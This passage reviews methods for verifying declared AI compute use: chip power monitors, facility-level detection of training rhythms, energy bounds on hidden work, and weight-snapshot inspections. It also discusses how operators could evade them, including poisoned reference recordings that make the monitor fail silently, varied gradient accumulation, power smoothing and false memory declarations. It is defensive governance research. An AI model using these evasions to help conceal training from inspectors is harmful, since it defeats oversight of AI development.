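where h(x) is the average number of splits that it takes to isolate x, and c is the number expected for a typical window, about 10 in this case. A window that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one that the trees isolate quickly scores closer to 1.

The check flags a window when its score exceeds a threshold τ. Kimpson set τ at the 95 percent quantile of scores from decode and idle recordings made on a different day, so 95 percent of those scores fall below it. This gave τ = 0.629, which corresponds to isolation in about seven splits.

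The check will flag some windows by mistake, so a single flag does not raise an alarm. The monitor starts a new five-second window every second and raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows. The alarm ends after five unflagged windows in a row.

### Results on one chip

The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9 percent of windows for each other disguise. On the test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows. Kimpson measured the detection rates on recordings from the development period, so they are weaker evidence than the false-alarm rates. The forest was fitted without any examples of training, though.

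The test day was also a trial of continuous monitoring. It included 192 episodes, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes, in which training was hidden in declared inference by time-sharing. Kimpson excluded four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

In 47 of these episodes, an alarm was already on when the training started, and Kimpson counted those episodes as caught. The alarms were probably left over from the previous episode, since an alarm takes several seconds to clear. The delay figure comes from the other 141 episodes. Kimpson did not hide any co-located training in the test day, so the continuous-monitoring result covers only time-sharing.

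The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. The test included only about 28 minutes of decode and no prefill. Kimpson calculates that zero alarms in that much decode are still compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. That uncertainty matters a great deal across thousands of chips.

The monitor's settings made little difference. Kimpson varied the quantile from 90 to 99 percent, and separately tried alarm rules ranging from two flagged windows out of three to five out of five. The monitor still detected all 188 episodes, with at most two false alarms during decode and four during idle.

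Kimpson also trained a random forest on labelled examples from the same chip and tested it on disguises missing from its training data. It did almost as well, although it caught only 76 percent of windows in one run with irregular step timing and raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. The test favoured the classifier, which had trained on examples of the declared work from the chip it was monitoring. Kimpson made separate recordings on the same chip, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design. A classifier trained on those wrongly flagged all the declared prefill and caught only 0.6 percent of the hardest co-located run.

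A classifier therefore also needs recordings of the declared work. A declared-work check is easier to build mainly because it doesn't require collecting examples of training, disguised or otherwise.

### Loud and silent failure

Kimpson calls the recordings of declared work the reference, and uses one part of it to build the forest and the other to set the threshold. Kimpson changed each part to see what happens when the reference is wrong.

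Suppose a prover declares decode, prefill and idle, but the inspectors record only decode as the reference. The check then treats prefill and idle as suspicious, even though nobody has cheated. With a reference of this kind, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong.

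The result is much worse if the inspectors build the forest from decode alone and then include idle in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle is so unlike decode that the forest gives it very high scores, which raise the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on decode. A working monitor also raises no alarm on decode, so a test on decode would not reveal the failure.

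| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Co-located training flagged | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 100% | Works: catches all 188 episodes, one false alarm |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | Fails loudly: almost always in alarm when the chip is idle |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | Fails silently: misses all 188 episodes, no false alarms |

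A silent failure can also hide one that would normally set off alarms. The last reference in the table was also missing prefill, which should have triggered alarms. But the threshold had risen above the prefill scores too, so the monitor flagged none of the prefill.

A dishonest prover can make the monitor fail by training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. If training gets into the recordings used to build the forest, the forest scores training as normal. If it gets into the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rises. A small amount can be enough, because the threshold depends only on the highest few percent of the scores. In both cases the monitor raises fewer alarms on declared work, so the verifier gets no warning.

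### What a positive control can catch

A monitor that raises no alarms may be working well or may have failed. The verifier can check with a positive control, which means running work it knows to be training and confirming that the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's experiment, the working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the one that had failed because of the idle recordings flagged 0.17 percent, so a single control run would have exposed the mistake.

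But ordinary training is a poor test of whether a prover has slightly raised the threshold. When the recordings used to set the threshold included a small amount of training, Kimpson's monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training windows, but it flagged none from the hardest-to-detect run in which training shared the chip with inference. Training that runs alone scores high because it is quite unlike declared inference, while training that shares the chip scores closer to the declared work and is the first to fall below a raised threshold.

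A useful control therefore has to be as close to declared work as the hidden training the verifier is worried about. This removes part of the method's main advantage, which is that the verifier can build the check without any examples of disguised training. It needs those examples to test whether the check still works, and it can test only the disguises it has thought of. Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor on a declared job that the verifier has deliberately left out of the reference, which should set off an alarm.

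### Getting a reference that the verifier can trust

Controls are a fallback, and it is better to ensure that the prover cannot train while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson did not have to solve this problem because he made the reference recordings himself. He compares it to inspecting nuclear warheads, where inspectors may check a warhead against a template, and the hard part is showing that the template came from a genuine warhead. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors read the prover's code for the same reason, but they doubt whether inspectors would be reading the right code, and that doubt applies directly to the reference.

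The verifier also has to record reference data on several days. In Kimpson's main test, the decode signature was stable over five days, and the check flagged only five of 850 decode windows, each the first in its run. The idle signature was less stable, and the check flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and 9 percent on the next. When Kimpson built a much smaller reference from about four minutes of a single decode run, the check flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days and 11 percent of those from the rest of the same run.

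Computer security researchers have faced a similar problem. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared the performance counters of GPU programs with trusted recordings to detect hacking. They argue that a single recording of a whole program is fragile, because other programs on the chip and changes in scheduling can shift or stretch the signal. They therefore put markers in the program and checked each short segment separately. This method is harder to use when the verifier distrusts the prover, because the prover controls the software and could send false markers.

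### What an alarm means

An alarm from a declared-work check means only that the chip's signals did not match the declared work. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, while the classifier raised no alarms. Both results were correct, because the monitor detects undeclared work and the classifier detects training.

A higher score isn't stronger evidence of training either. Ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. This is probably because the trees split only within the range of the declared work, so a window far outside that range gets much the same score as one just beyond it.

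Kimpson suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the agreement. The prover may have changed its software or made a mistake. Kimpson's approach seems sensible, but someone has to investigate every alarm, and Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access inspectors should get.

The approach depends on a rule that the prover must declare all its work, because otherwise new but innocent work would constantly set off alarms. Undeclared work then breaks the rule even when it is harmless. The rule may be reasonable for a datacentre that serves a few models, but it would be a heavy burden for a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like.

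Checking an openly declared training run would require a reference for training, such as the Llama traces in *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*. A one-class model built on such a reference could help confirm that a chip was training as declared, but it could not show that the run used the declared data or produced the declared weights.

### How far the results reach

The gap between declared and hidden work was small, even in these favourable conditions. The hidden run closest to declared work scored as low as 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629. Kimpson set that threshold from one short recording of decode and one of idle. When he resampled these recordings to estimate the uncertainty, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, which leaves a margin of 0.017 at the upper end.

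The recorder also had no filter to remove fast fluctuations, which can then show up in the data as slower ones. This hardly affects training recordings, where the current is large, but on an idle chip the false signal may be up to 13 times as strong as the real one. Idle windows largely set the threshold, so a different recorder could change it.

Kimpson's study used one GPU and one small model and did not test a probe that covers several chips at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* also looks for training where inference was declared, using a meter for the whole building, but its power data are simulated.

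The declared work was simple too. A company that serves dozens of models to a changing number of users would have to declare far more, and the reference would need recordings of every kind of work. Nobody has measured how many recordings that would take, or whether the check would still catch hidden training with such a varied reference. Hidden training would have more kinds of declared work to resemble, so the detection rate could well fall.

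Kimpson fixed the disguises in the experiment in advance, and did not let an operator study the monitor and adjust the training until the monitor's scores fell below the threshold. The disguises also did not include adapter training mixed with inference. Scher and Thiergart consider a much stronger opponent, a state with ample resources that can run any code it likes on its chips.

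## What can power measurements show about a whole datacentre?

Putting a probe on every chip would require thousands of instruments, each inside a machine that the operator controls. A single meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a building covers many chips and is easier to protect from tampering. But it might take ten readings a second, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million, and it measures only the combined power of all the jobs running on those chips. A verifier can look for the repeating pattern of training in that signal, or use the total energy to put an upper limit on how much computing took place.

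### The rhythm of a large run

The chips in a large training run pause together to exchange gradients, so their power swings add up. Every few seconds, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) notes that grid monitoring reports have linked AI datacentres to oscillations of about one cycle a second.

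In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector for this cycle and tested it on simulated power traces because they had no recordings from a real facility. The training part of the simulation comes from Ko and Zhu, who took their values from published studies because facility measurements were not public. In it, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, the chips spend 55 to 80 percent of each cycle at high power, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. The team built the inference part itself, and that part has weaker support because they did not compare it with real traces.

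In the simulated facility, one job uses 90 percent of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is inference in the innocent version and training in the guilty version. The detector therefore looks for one dominant training run, and small training jobs are part of the normal background.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

A steady power cycle would be easy to find because all its strength would fall at one frequency. In real runs the frequency drifts, because one overheating GPU or congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of simulated runs that kept a steady pace, but only 23 percent of those whose frequency wandered by about 0.4 cycles a second.

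The new detector uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a quantity that changes over time and that an observer can only infer from noisy data. Here that quantity is the frequency of the training cycle. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each, and gives that path the score

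V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ · Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, and L is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median for the frame. The penalty λ, set to 1, applies to each step up or down between neighbouring frequencies. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such models, finds the best path without trying every one.

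Training leaves a strong line that the path can follow even when the line bends. Inference leaves scattered strong points, and a path that jumps between them loses most of its score to the penalty. The researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of traces without training exceeded it. The detector then caught every training run when the frequency wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96 percent of runs when it wandered by 1.5.

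The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with one-second averaging, detection fell to about a third. Equipment already in a datacentre may not be fast enough, so a verifier would probably need its own meter. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GPUs, where the power supplies in each rack average their readings over one second.

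### Adding up evidence over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent error rate per window would produce about three false flags a day. The researchers combined the windows with an anytime-valid test, which lets a verifier check the result after every window and stop at any time without raising the overall false-alarm rate.

For each window, the test computes p, roughly the share of 5,000 innocent simulated windows that score at least as high. It converts p into a factor

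e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the factors from all the windows so far. An alarm starts when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The highest possible factor is about 35, so two such windows, or ten minutes of readings, are enough for an alarm. Across innocent windows the factor averages no more than 1, which means that the product has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

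### Hiding the rhythm

The team tried eight ways of disguising the run, and the detector caught at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of the 46 settings tested. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24 percent of windows, and the setting that hid that many made training take 2.6 times as long per token.

Varying the work in each step was the only disguise that worked well. An operator who uses gradient accumulation can change how many forward and backward passes come before each update, so the cycle keeps changing length while the chips stay busy. The best version hid 73 percent of windows with no loss of speed.

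The disguise slows learning because a larger batch gives a better update, but with diminishing returns. In a standard model, the progress from a batch of size B is B / (B + B_noise), where B_noise depends on the task and was about 14 in the researchers' runs. Going from 8 passes per update to 64 uses eight times the data but makes only about 2.3 times the progress. When the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights on one A100, the disguised run needed 93 percent more data to reach the same loss, or 81 percent more after they tuned its settings. It is unknown whether the penalty is similar for much larger models.

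Over a simulated day, the anytime-valid test caught 44 percent of these disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent by the end. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching longer would not have helped. When a cruder disguise hid 55 percent of windows, the test caught every run within six hours.

### What the simulation leaves out

Datacentre operators already smooth out power swings because large ones can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that runs dummy calculations when a GPU's power would otherwise dip, drawing up to about 800 watts per GPU. On a real training cluster, it removed the pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3 percent. The disguises in the simulation slowed training far more, so this result weakens the conclusion that hiding training requires a large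 slowdown.

The simulated detector caught every run whose pauses the operator had filled with extra work, but it may have been helped by the small background training jobs, which kept their normal rhythm. Nobody has tried the detector on a real cluster with smoothed power draw. If a battery does the smoothing, the verifier can move the meter to the chips' side of the battery. That does not help against software smoothing, because each chip's own power draw is already flat.

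Work other than training can also draw power in a steady rhythm. In a separate test, the researchers' three classification rules labelled five kinds of non-training load as training at least 97 percent of the time. These included inference requests that arrive in regular pulses and a power controller that oscillates. An alarm from a facility meter therefore shows a persistent rhythm, but the verifier still has to find its cause.

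The detector may also miss runs with slow training steps. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses steps of one to ten seconds, and steps longer than about 3.3 seconds repeat at frequencies below the range the detector searches. A verifier could extend the range by using longer frames. The simulated background stays the same all day, whereas *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities where jobs arrive, run for hours or days, and leave.

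One training run can also span several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to detect simultaneous power swings at different substations, using the one-second readings that grid operators already collect. In a simulated grid with three AI datacentres, the method caught 52 percent of the windows with synchronised swings and wrongly flagged 20.8 percent of the others. Cooling systems with a shared cycle made even independent sites look partly synchronised. These results are too weak for enforcement, but the method was designed to warn grid operators about sudden loads, not to find forbidden training.

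All of these methods work only if the verifier knows about the facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find datacentres above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 GPUs) but may miss smaller ones.

### How much hidden computing a power reading allows

Hidden work uses energy even when the rhythm reveals nothing. Kimpson and colleagues measured how far energy use limits hidden work on A100 GPUs. They define β as the largest amount of hidden computing that the power readings cannot rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period using the declared number format.

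Hidden work needs free time on the chip. It also needs energy that the verifier could mistake for the energy of declared work. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, then

β(h) = min [ h · (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + b , (1 − h) · γ ]

where r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, r_cov is the lowest cost of a hidden one, b allows for uncertainty about the power that the chip draws anyway, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs. More declared work gives more energy to hide behind but leaves less time.

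In measurements, declared work in 16-bit numbers used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The least energy-intensive hidden work, in 8-bit integers, used 0.51 picojoules per operation and could run twice as fast. The worst case comes when declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity. A power reading then cannot rule out that the chip did 1.16 times as many hidden operations (β = 1.16) as it could have done in the declared format over the whole period.

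That figure assumes that every quantity is at its best for the operator at once, which may be impossible. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers ran the declared work on values that use little energy and filled the difference with 8-bit work. They hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using enough extra energy to raise an alarm. The worst case for a verifier who knows only the power and the declared format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

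The bound tightens as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table adds to the one above.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest β |
|---|---|
| The power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the 8-bit transformer layers that the team measured | 0.071 |
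| The chip never falls to the power level of an unused chip | 0.059 |

These conditions are hard to meet. No tool today gives the verifier an independent reading of the clock speed, and without one, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. The third row excludes the hidden work that drew the least power in the measurements, which was multiplication by zeros. Some restriction is reasonable because that work is useless, but the team measured only two arrangements of one model's layers.

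Kimpson and colleagues measured single GPUs using the chips' built-in energy counters, and they do not derive a bound for a whole facility. As a rough guide, if the same shares held for 10,000 H100s over 90 days (900,000 chip-days), a β of 0.34 would leave room for about 306,000 hidden chip-days. That is enough for two training runs of 10^25 operations, on Shavit's estimate of 115,000 chip-days each. A β of 0.059 would leave about 53,000, too few for one such run but enough for 14 runs the size of GPT-3's.

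### Number formats and operation counts

Low-precision formats store each number in fewer bits, so a chip can do more operations a second and use less energy for each one. The A100's peak rate is 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. At those rates, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 5.9 million A100-days in 32-bit, 371,000 in 16-bit and 185,000 in 8-bit. A verifier who assumes the wrong format when converting chip time into operations could be wrong by a factor of up to 32.

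A rule that limits only floating-point operations leaves out integer operations. The US executive order of October 2023 covered both but set a single threshold, so an 8-bit operation counted as much as a 32-bit one. A counter that registers only one number format would miss work done in another.

Koopmanschap and Barten mention an alternative, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operation rate by the number of bits in each operand. The A100 scores the same in 16-bit (312 × 16) as in 8-bit (624 × 8), so switching between them gives no advantage. This is a fairer measure of a chip's capacity, but it does not show how much a model learns from each operation. Two of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including one by Scher and Thiergart, include limits on a chip's operation rate or number formats.

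How much the gap matters depends on whether developers can train good models in low precision. Kimpson and colleagues think training a frontier model from scratch in 8-bit integers is not viable, and they expect training to use 16-bit formats. If hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, their worst-case β falls from 1.16 to 0.66. But 8-bit floating point is a different format from 8-bit integers, and Ardestani and colleagues used it to test matrix multiplication when planning a cluster for pre-training. A rule that assumes 16-bit training could therefore become outdated.

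### False alarms across many chips

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags across a datacentre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier catches 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of other work. If 100 of 100,000 chips were training, it would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,057 others, so only about 3 percent of the flagged chips would be training. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

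Continuous monitoring has the same problem. Kimpson's check of declared work produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,136 an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Kimpson's upper limit for idle chips, 0.6 alarms an hour, would mean 6,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. To keep false alarms to one a day across that many chips, each chip could average only one every 27 years.

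Repeated observation helps if the errors are independent. Suppose the verifier in the first example flags a chip only when three windows look like training. If each window had an independent 3.06 percent chance of a false positive, the verifier would flag only about 3 chips that are not training, along with 97 of the 100 that are.

In practice, errors are often not independent across windows. A program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next, as when Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier labelled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. If 3.06 percent of innocent programs always look like training, the same 3,057 chips would be flagged after three windows or three hundred. The anytime-valid test has the same weakness, because it would accumulate evidence of training against a facility whose innocent work has a steady rhythm. The test's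 false-alarm limit holds only if the innocent windows used for comparison resemble the facility's own work.

A verifier can also compare chips with each other. Chips in a large run work in step and exchange data, so 100 connected chips flagged together are stronger evidence than 100 scattered ones. This comparison can't help detect a fine-tuning job on a single chip. A facility meter produces one signal for the whole building, so its errors don't multiply with the number of chips, but a small job can be lost in that signal.

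## What does a weight snapshot prove, and how many chips must be inspected?

Power readings can suggest that a chip is training a model, but they cannot identify the model or its training data. The weight snapshots in Shavit's 2023 design record part of the model itself. Inspectors visit only a sample of the chips, so the design also needs a way to calculate how large that sample must be.

### How a chip records a snapshot

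1. At every tick of its clock, the chip has a tiny chance of starting a snapshot. When this happens, the firmware interrupts the running program and briefly freezes the chip.
2. The firmware sends a copy of the chip's shard of the weights to the host, the ordinary processor that manages the accelerator. The host saves the copy in the prover's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same region of memory.
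4. The firmware either keeps the hash in permanent memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash, the chip waits for the server to acknowledge it before resuming.
5. The prover reports each hash to the verifier, along with hashes of the training transcript that explains it.
6. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the matching data.

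The recorded hash commits the prover to the weights without the verifier needing to see them. Only the original shard produces that hash, so a prover who loses or alters the saved copy cannot satisfy the inspectors. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

Chips must record snapshots at random times because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The chance of a snapshot is also the same at every moment. A chip that has just recorded one is as likely as any other to record another in the next minute, so the prover never has a safe period. A training run also cannot keep its weights out of memory for long, since every forward pass needs them.

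### What one shard can prove

A snapshot alone shows only that one chip's memory held certain numbers at one moment. The verifier does not know the rest of the model, or even how many other shards it has. The snapshot also can't show whether the chip was training the model or only running it.

The snapshot is useful because the same numbers are very hard to produce in any other way. A shard holds millions or billions of values, so even if each were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards. The run's starting weights, settings and data, and the order in which the chips processed the data, almost completely determine which shard appears in the snapshot. That shard also reflects the whole run, because the gradients that shaped it depended on the layers held by other chips.

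To explain one shard, the prover must therefore supply a transcript of the entire run. The verifier checks the transcript by re-running parts of it on computers both sides trust, and can then work out how much computation the run used, examine its data and test the finished model. Since one shard is enough, inspectors need to find only one of the chips that took part.

The re-run will not reproduce the shard exactly, because small hardware differences make identical runs diverge. The verifier uses the hash to confirm that the prover has handed over the original shard, then checks that the re-run comes close enough to it.

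This reasoning is plausible but unproven. A prover could invent the shards that the verifier never sees and claim that the recorded one came from a different, permitted model. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as forging a record for a complete model, because the invented layers would need a believable training history and would have to pass exactly the right inputs and gradients to the real shard. That is only an intuition, and it assumes that the shard contains weights from more than one layer.

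### What inspectors do

Inspectors check chips in person because an owner could tamper with the hardware and falsify its reports. Most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

An inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one the verifier asked for, which also shows that the prover has not secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads the stored hashes, to compare them with the prover's transcripts, and looks for signs of tampering with the recording mechanism. The inspection can take place in the datacentre, or the prover can remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site, which may suit a prover who does not want foreign inspectors in the building.

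Random sampling works only if the verifier knows which chips exist, so governments would track chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the verifier wants to catch a run of H operations with probability p. The prover owns C chips, each doing a operations per day, and spreads the run over T days. The verifier inspects s chips every T_m days, and each chip records an average of f snapshots per day.

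The run needs at least H/(aT) chips. This assumes that the chips work at full speed and lose no time coordinating, so a real run would use more of them and be easier to catch. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is therefore at least

H / (aTC)

The chip also has to have recorded a snapshot. Events that occur at a constant random rate follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no snapshot in T_m days is e^(−f·T_m). The chance that one inspection succeeds is

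q = (H / (aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

During the run, the verifier carries out T/T_m rounds of s inspections. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)^(s·T/T_m), and the verifier wants this to be at most 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · T_m/T

The formula is slightly conservative. Hashes stay on the chip, so in later rounds a chip is more likely to hold one than the formula implies.

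A training run the size of GPT-3 takes 3,640 H100-days, or 10 chips running for a year. If the prover owns 1,000 chips, a random chip has a 1 percent chance of having taken part. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1) and inspections every 30 days, so 95 percent of the chips in the run hold a snapshot after one period. One inspection then succeeds with probability 0.0095. For a 90 percent chance of catching the run, the verifier needs about 240 inspections over the year, or 20 chips every 30 days.

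The table gives the number of inspections a year for runs of different sizes, with the same assumptions. The two largest are projections.

| Training run | Operations | H100-days | Prover owns 1,000 chips | Prover owns 100,000 chips | Prover owns 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM, a Google language model | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29,600 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
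| Model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 115,000 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Model with a trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.47 million | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

When the forbidden run would occupy only a small part of the prover's chips, ln(1 − q) is close to −q and T cancels out. With Shavit's settings, the verifier then needs about 2.4 inspections a year for each forbidden run that the prover's chips could complete in a year. A thousand H100s could complete about 100 runs the size of GPT-3 in a year, which gives roughly 240 inspections. If chips become twice as fast, or the rule covers runs half as large, the verifier needs twice as many inspections.

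By the same formula, raising the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent doubles the number of inspections. In the GPT-3 example, recording a snapshot every hundred days instead of every ten would require about 3.7 times as many inspections, while recording one every day would reduce the number by only about 5 percent. A snapshot every ten days is therefore a reasonable compromise for runs of this size.

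When a rule limits total computation to H operations, a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the prover could still have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least 2H operations. A regulator that wants to catch runs of 10^25 operations would have to set the legal limit at half that figure, which doubles the number of inspections.

### Whether the prover can beat the sample

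A prover might train on fewer chips for longer, so that inspectors are less likely to pick one of them. But a longer run also goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that these two effects nearly cancel, and that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 percent even if the run takes 100 times as long.

Using more chips for less time does not help the prover either. The total chip time and the expected number of snapshots stay the same, but the snapshots are spread over more chips, so an inspector is more likely to find one.

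Cooperation between provers is a more serious problem. If several companies each lend a few chips to one run, an audit of any single company finds only a small part of it. A government could force its companies to do this. To counter this, Shavit's design treats all the chips in the world as a single fleet and samples from it, which takes many more inspections.

Shavit estimates that a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

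That is encouraging, but the figure is out of date. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million datacentre GPUs in 2023, so the world probably has more than 10 million by now. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion. Checking a thousand chips a year means checking four or five every working day, which seems realistic only if owners bring their chips to central sites. The estimate also leaves out the staff and computers needed to check the transcripts.

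### Finding the weights in memory

The firmware has to copy the right part of memory, and every training program arranges its memory differently. The weights can also be a small part of the contents. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková et al., 2025) describes a tool that saves the full state of a GPU program so that it can restart after a fault. In the paper's tests, a program training GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, filled 58 gigabytes of GPU memory. At four bytes each, the weights would take up only 6 gigabytes. Most of the rest is probably gradients, optimizer averages, intermediate results and memory that the software has reserved.

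Shavit suggests that the prover could declare where the weights are, and the chip could record the compiled program. The verifier could later compare that program with the source code and work out how it used the memory. A stricter version would let a chip run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed, much as Apple restricts the apps on an iPhone.

Baker and colleagues propose that system software check the declaration while the program runs, since real weights behave in recognisable ways. During training, for example, they take part in the operations that combine results across chips, and they are the main output when the run ends. But a prover could disguise the stored weights, which the researchers list as an open problem.

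A false declaration would defeat the design. If the prover could keep a harmless model's weights in the declared region and train a forbidden model elsewhere in memory, every snapshot would match an honest transcript. The harmless weights would take up some memory, but this seems a minor drawback for the prover.

### Work that is not AI

Scientists also use accelerators for tasks such as climate modelling, which have no neural network weights to record. The firmware cannot easily distinguish these tasks from training, so Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers find a reliable way to do so. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor, and the verifier would press the prover to include more over time.

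The 2026 power classifiers could flag exempt chips that appear to be training, although they sometimes miss disguised runs. Alternatively, every chip could record its memory and code, and the verifier could work out afterwards which records came from AI. Inference is easier to check, because a running model's weights are in memory and the verifier can trace them to a training run in the same way.

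### Pauses in a synchronised run

All the chips in a large run may have to wait while one of them records a snapshot. If each of 10,000 chips records a snapshot every ten days, the run could pause about 1,000 times a day.

Nobody has measured how long such snapshots take, but Stoyanov and colleagues timed a similar operation. Their tool took 4.9 seconds to copy the GPU's memory to the host when the GPU was training a small model, and 28 seconds when it was training GPT-2 XL. If each of the 1,000 daily pauses took 28 seconds and none overlapped, training would stop for nearly eight hours a day. At 4.9 seconds each, it would stop for about 80 minutes.

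A recorder built for the purpose could be much faster. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the speed of an H100's connection to its server as 128 gigabytes a second. At that speed, copying all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory would take about 0.6 seconds, so 1,000 pauses a day would take about ten minutes, or 0.7 percent of the day. The difference matters because Shavit notes that provers would accept a 1 percent overhead far more readily than 20 percent.

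The verifier could also use fewer snapshots and have a trusted server request them. But each request would have to pass through the prover's systems, and the prover could swap the weights before passing it on.

### Chips already sold

The design needs chips with secure firmware, and in 2023 owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips without all the necessary features. Governments may be unable to upgrade these chips, or even find them. The total capacity of these unmonitored chips sets a minimum on the size of run that the system can reliably detect, because a smaller run could take place entirely on them. In a summary of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Curtis and Wyckoff warn that as AI computation gets cheaper, chips made for other purposes, such as medical equipment, could also train harmful models.

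Replacing the chips would be slow and expensive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add new security hardware to its designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

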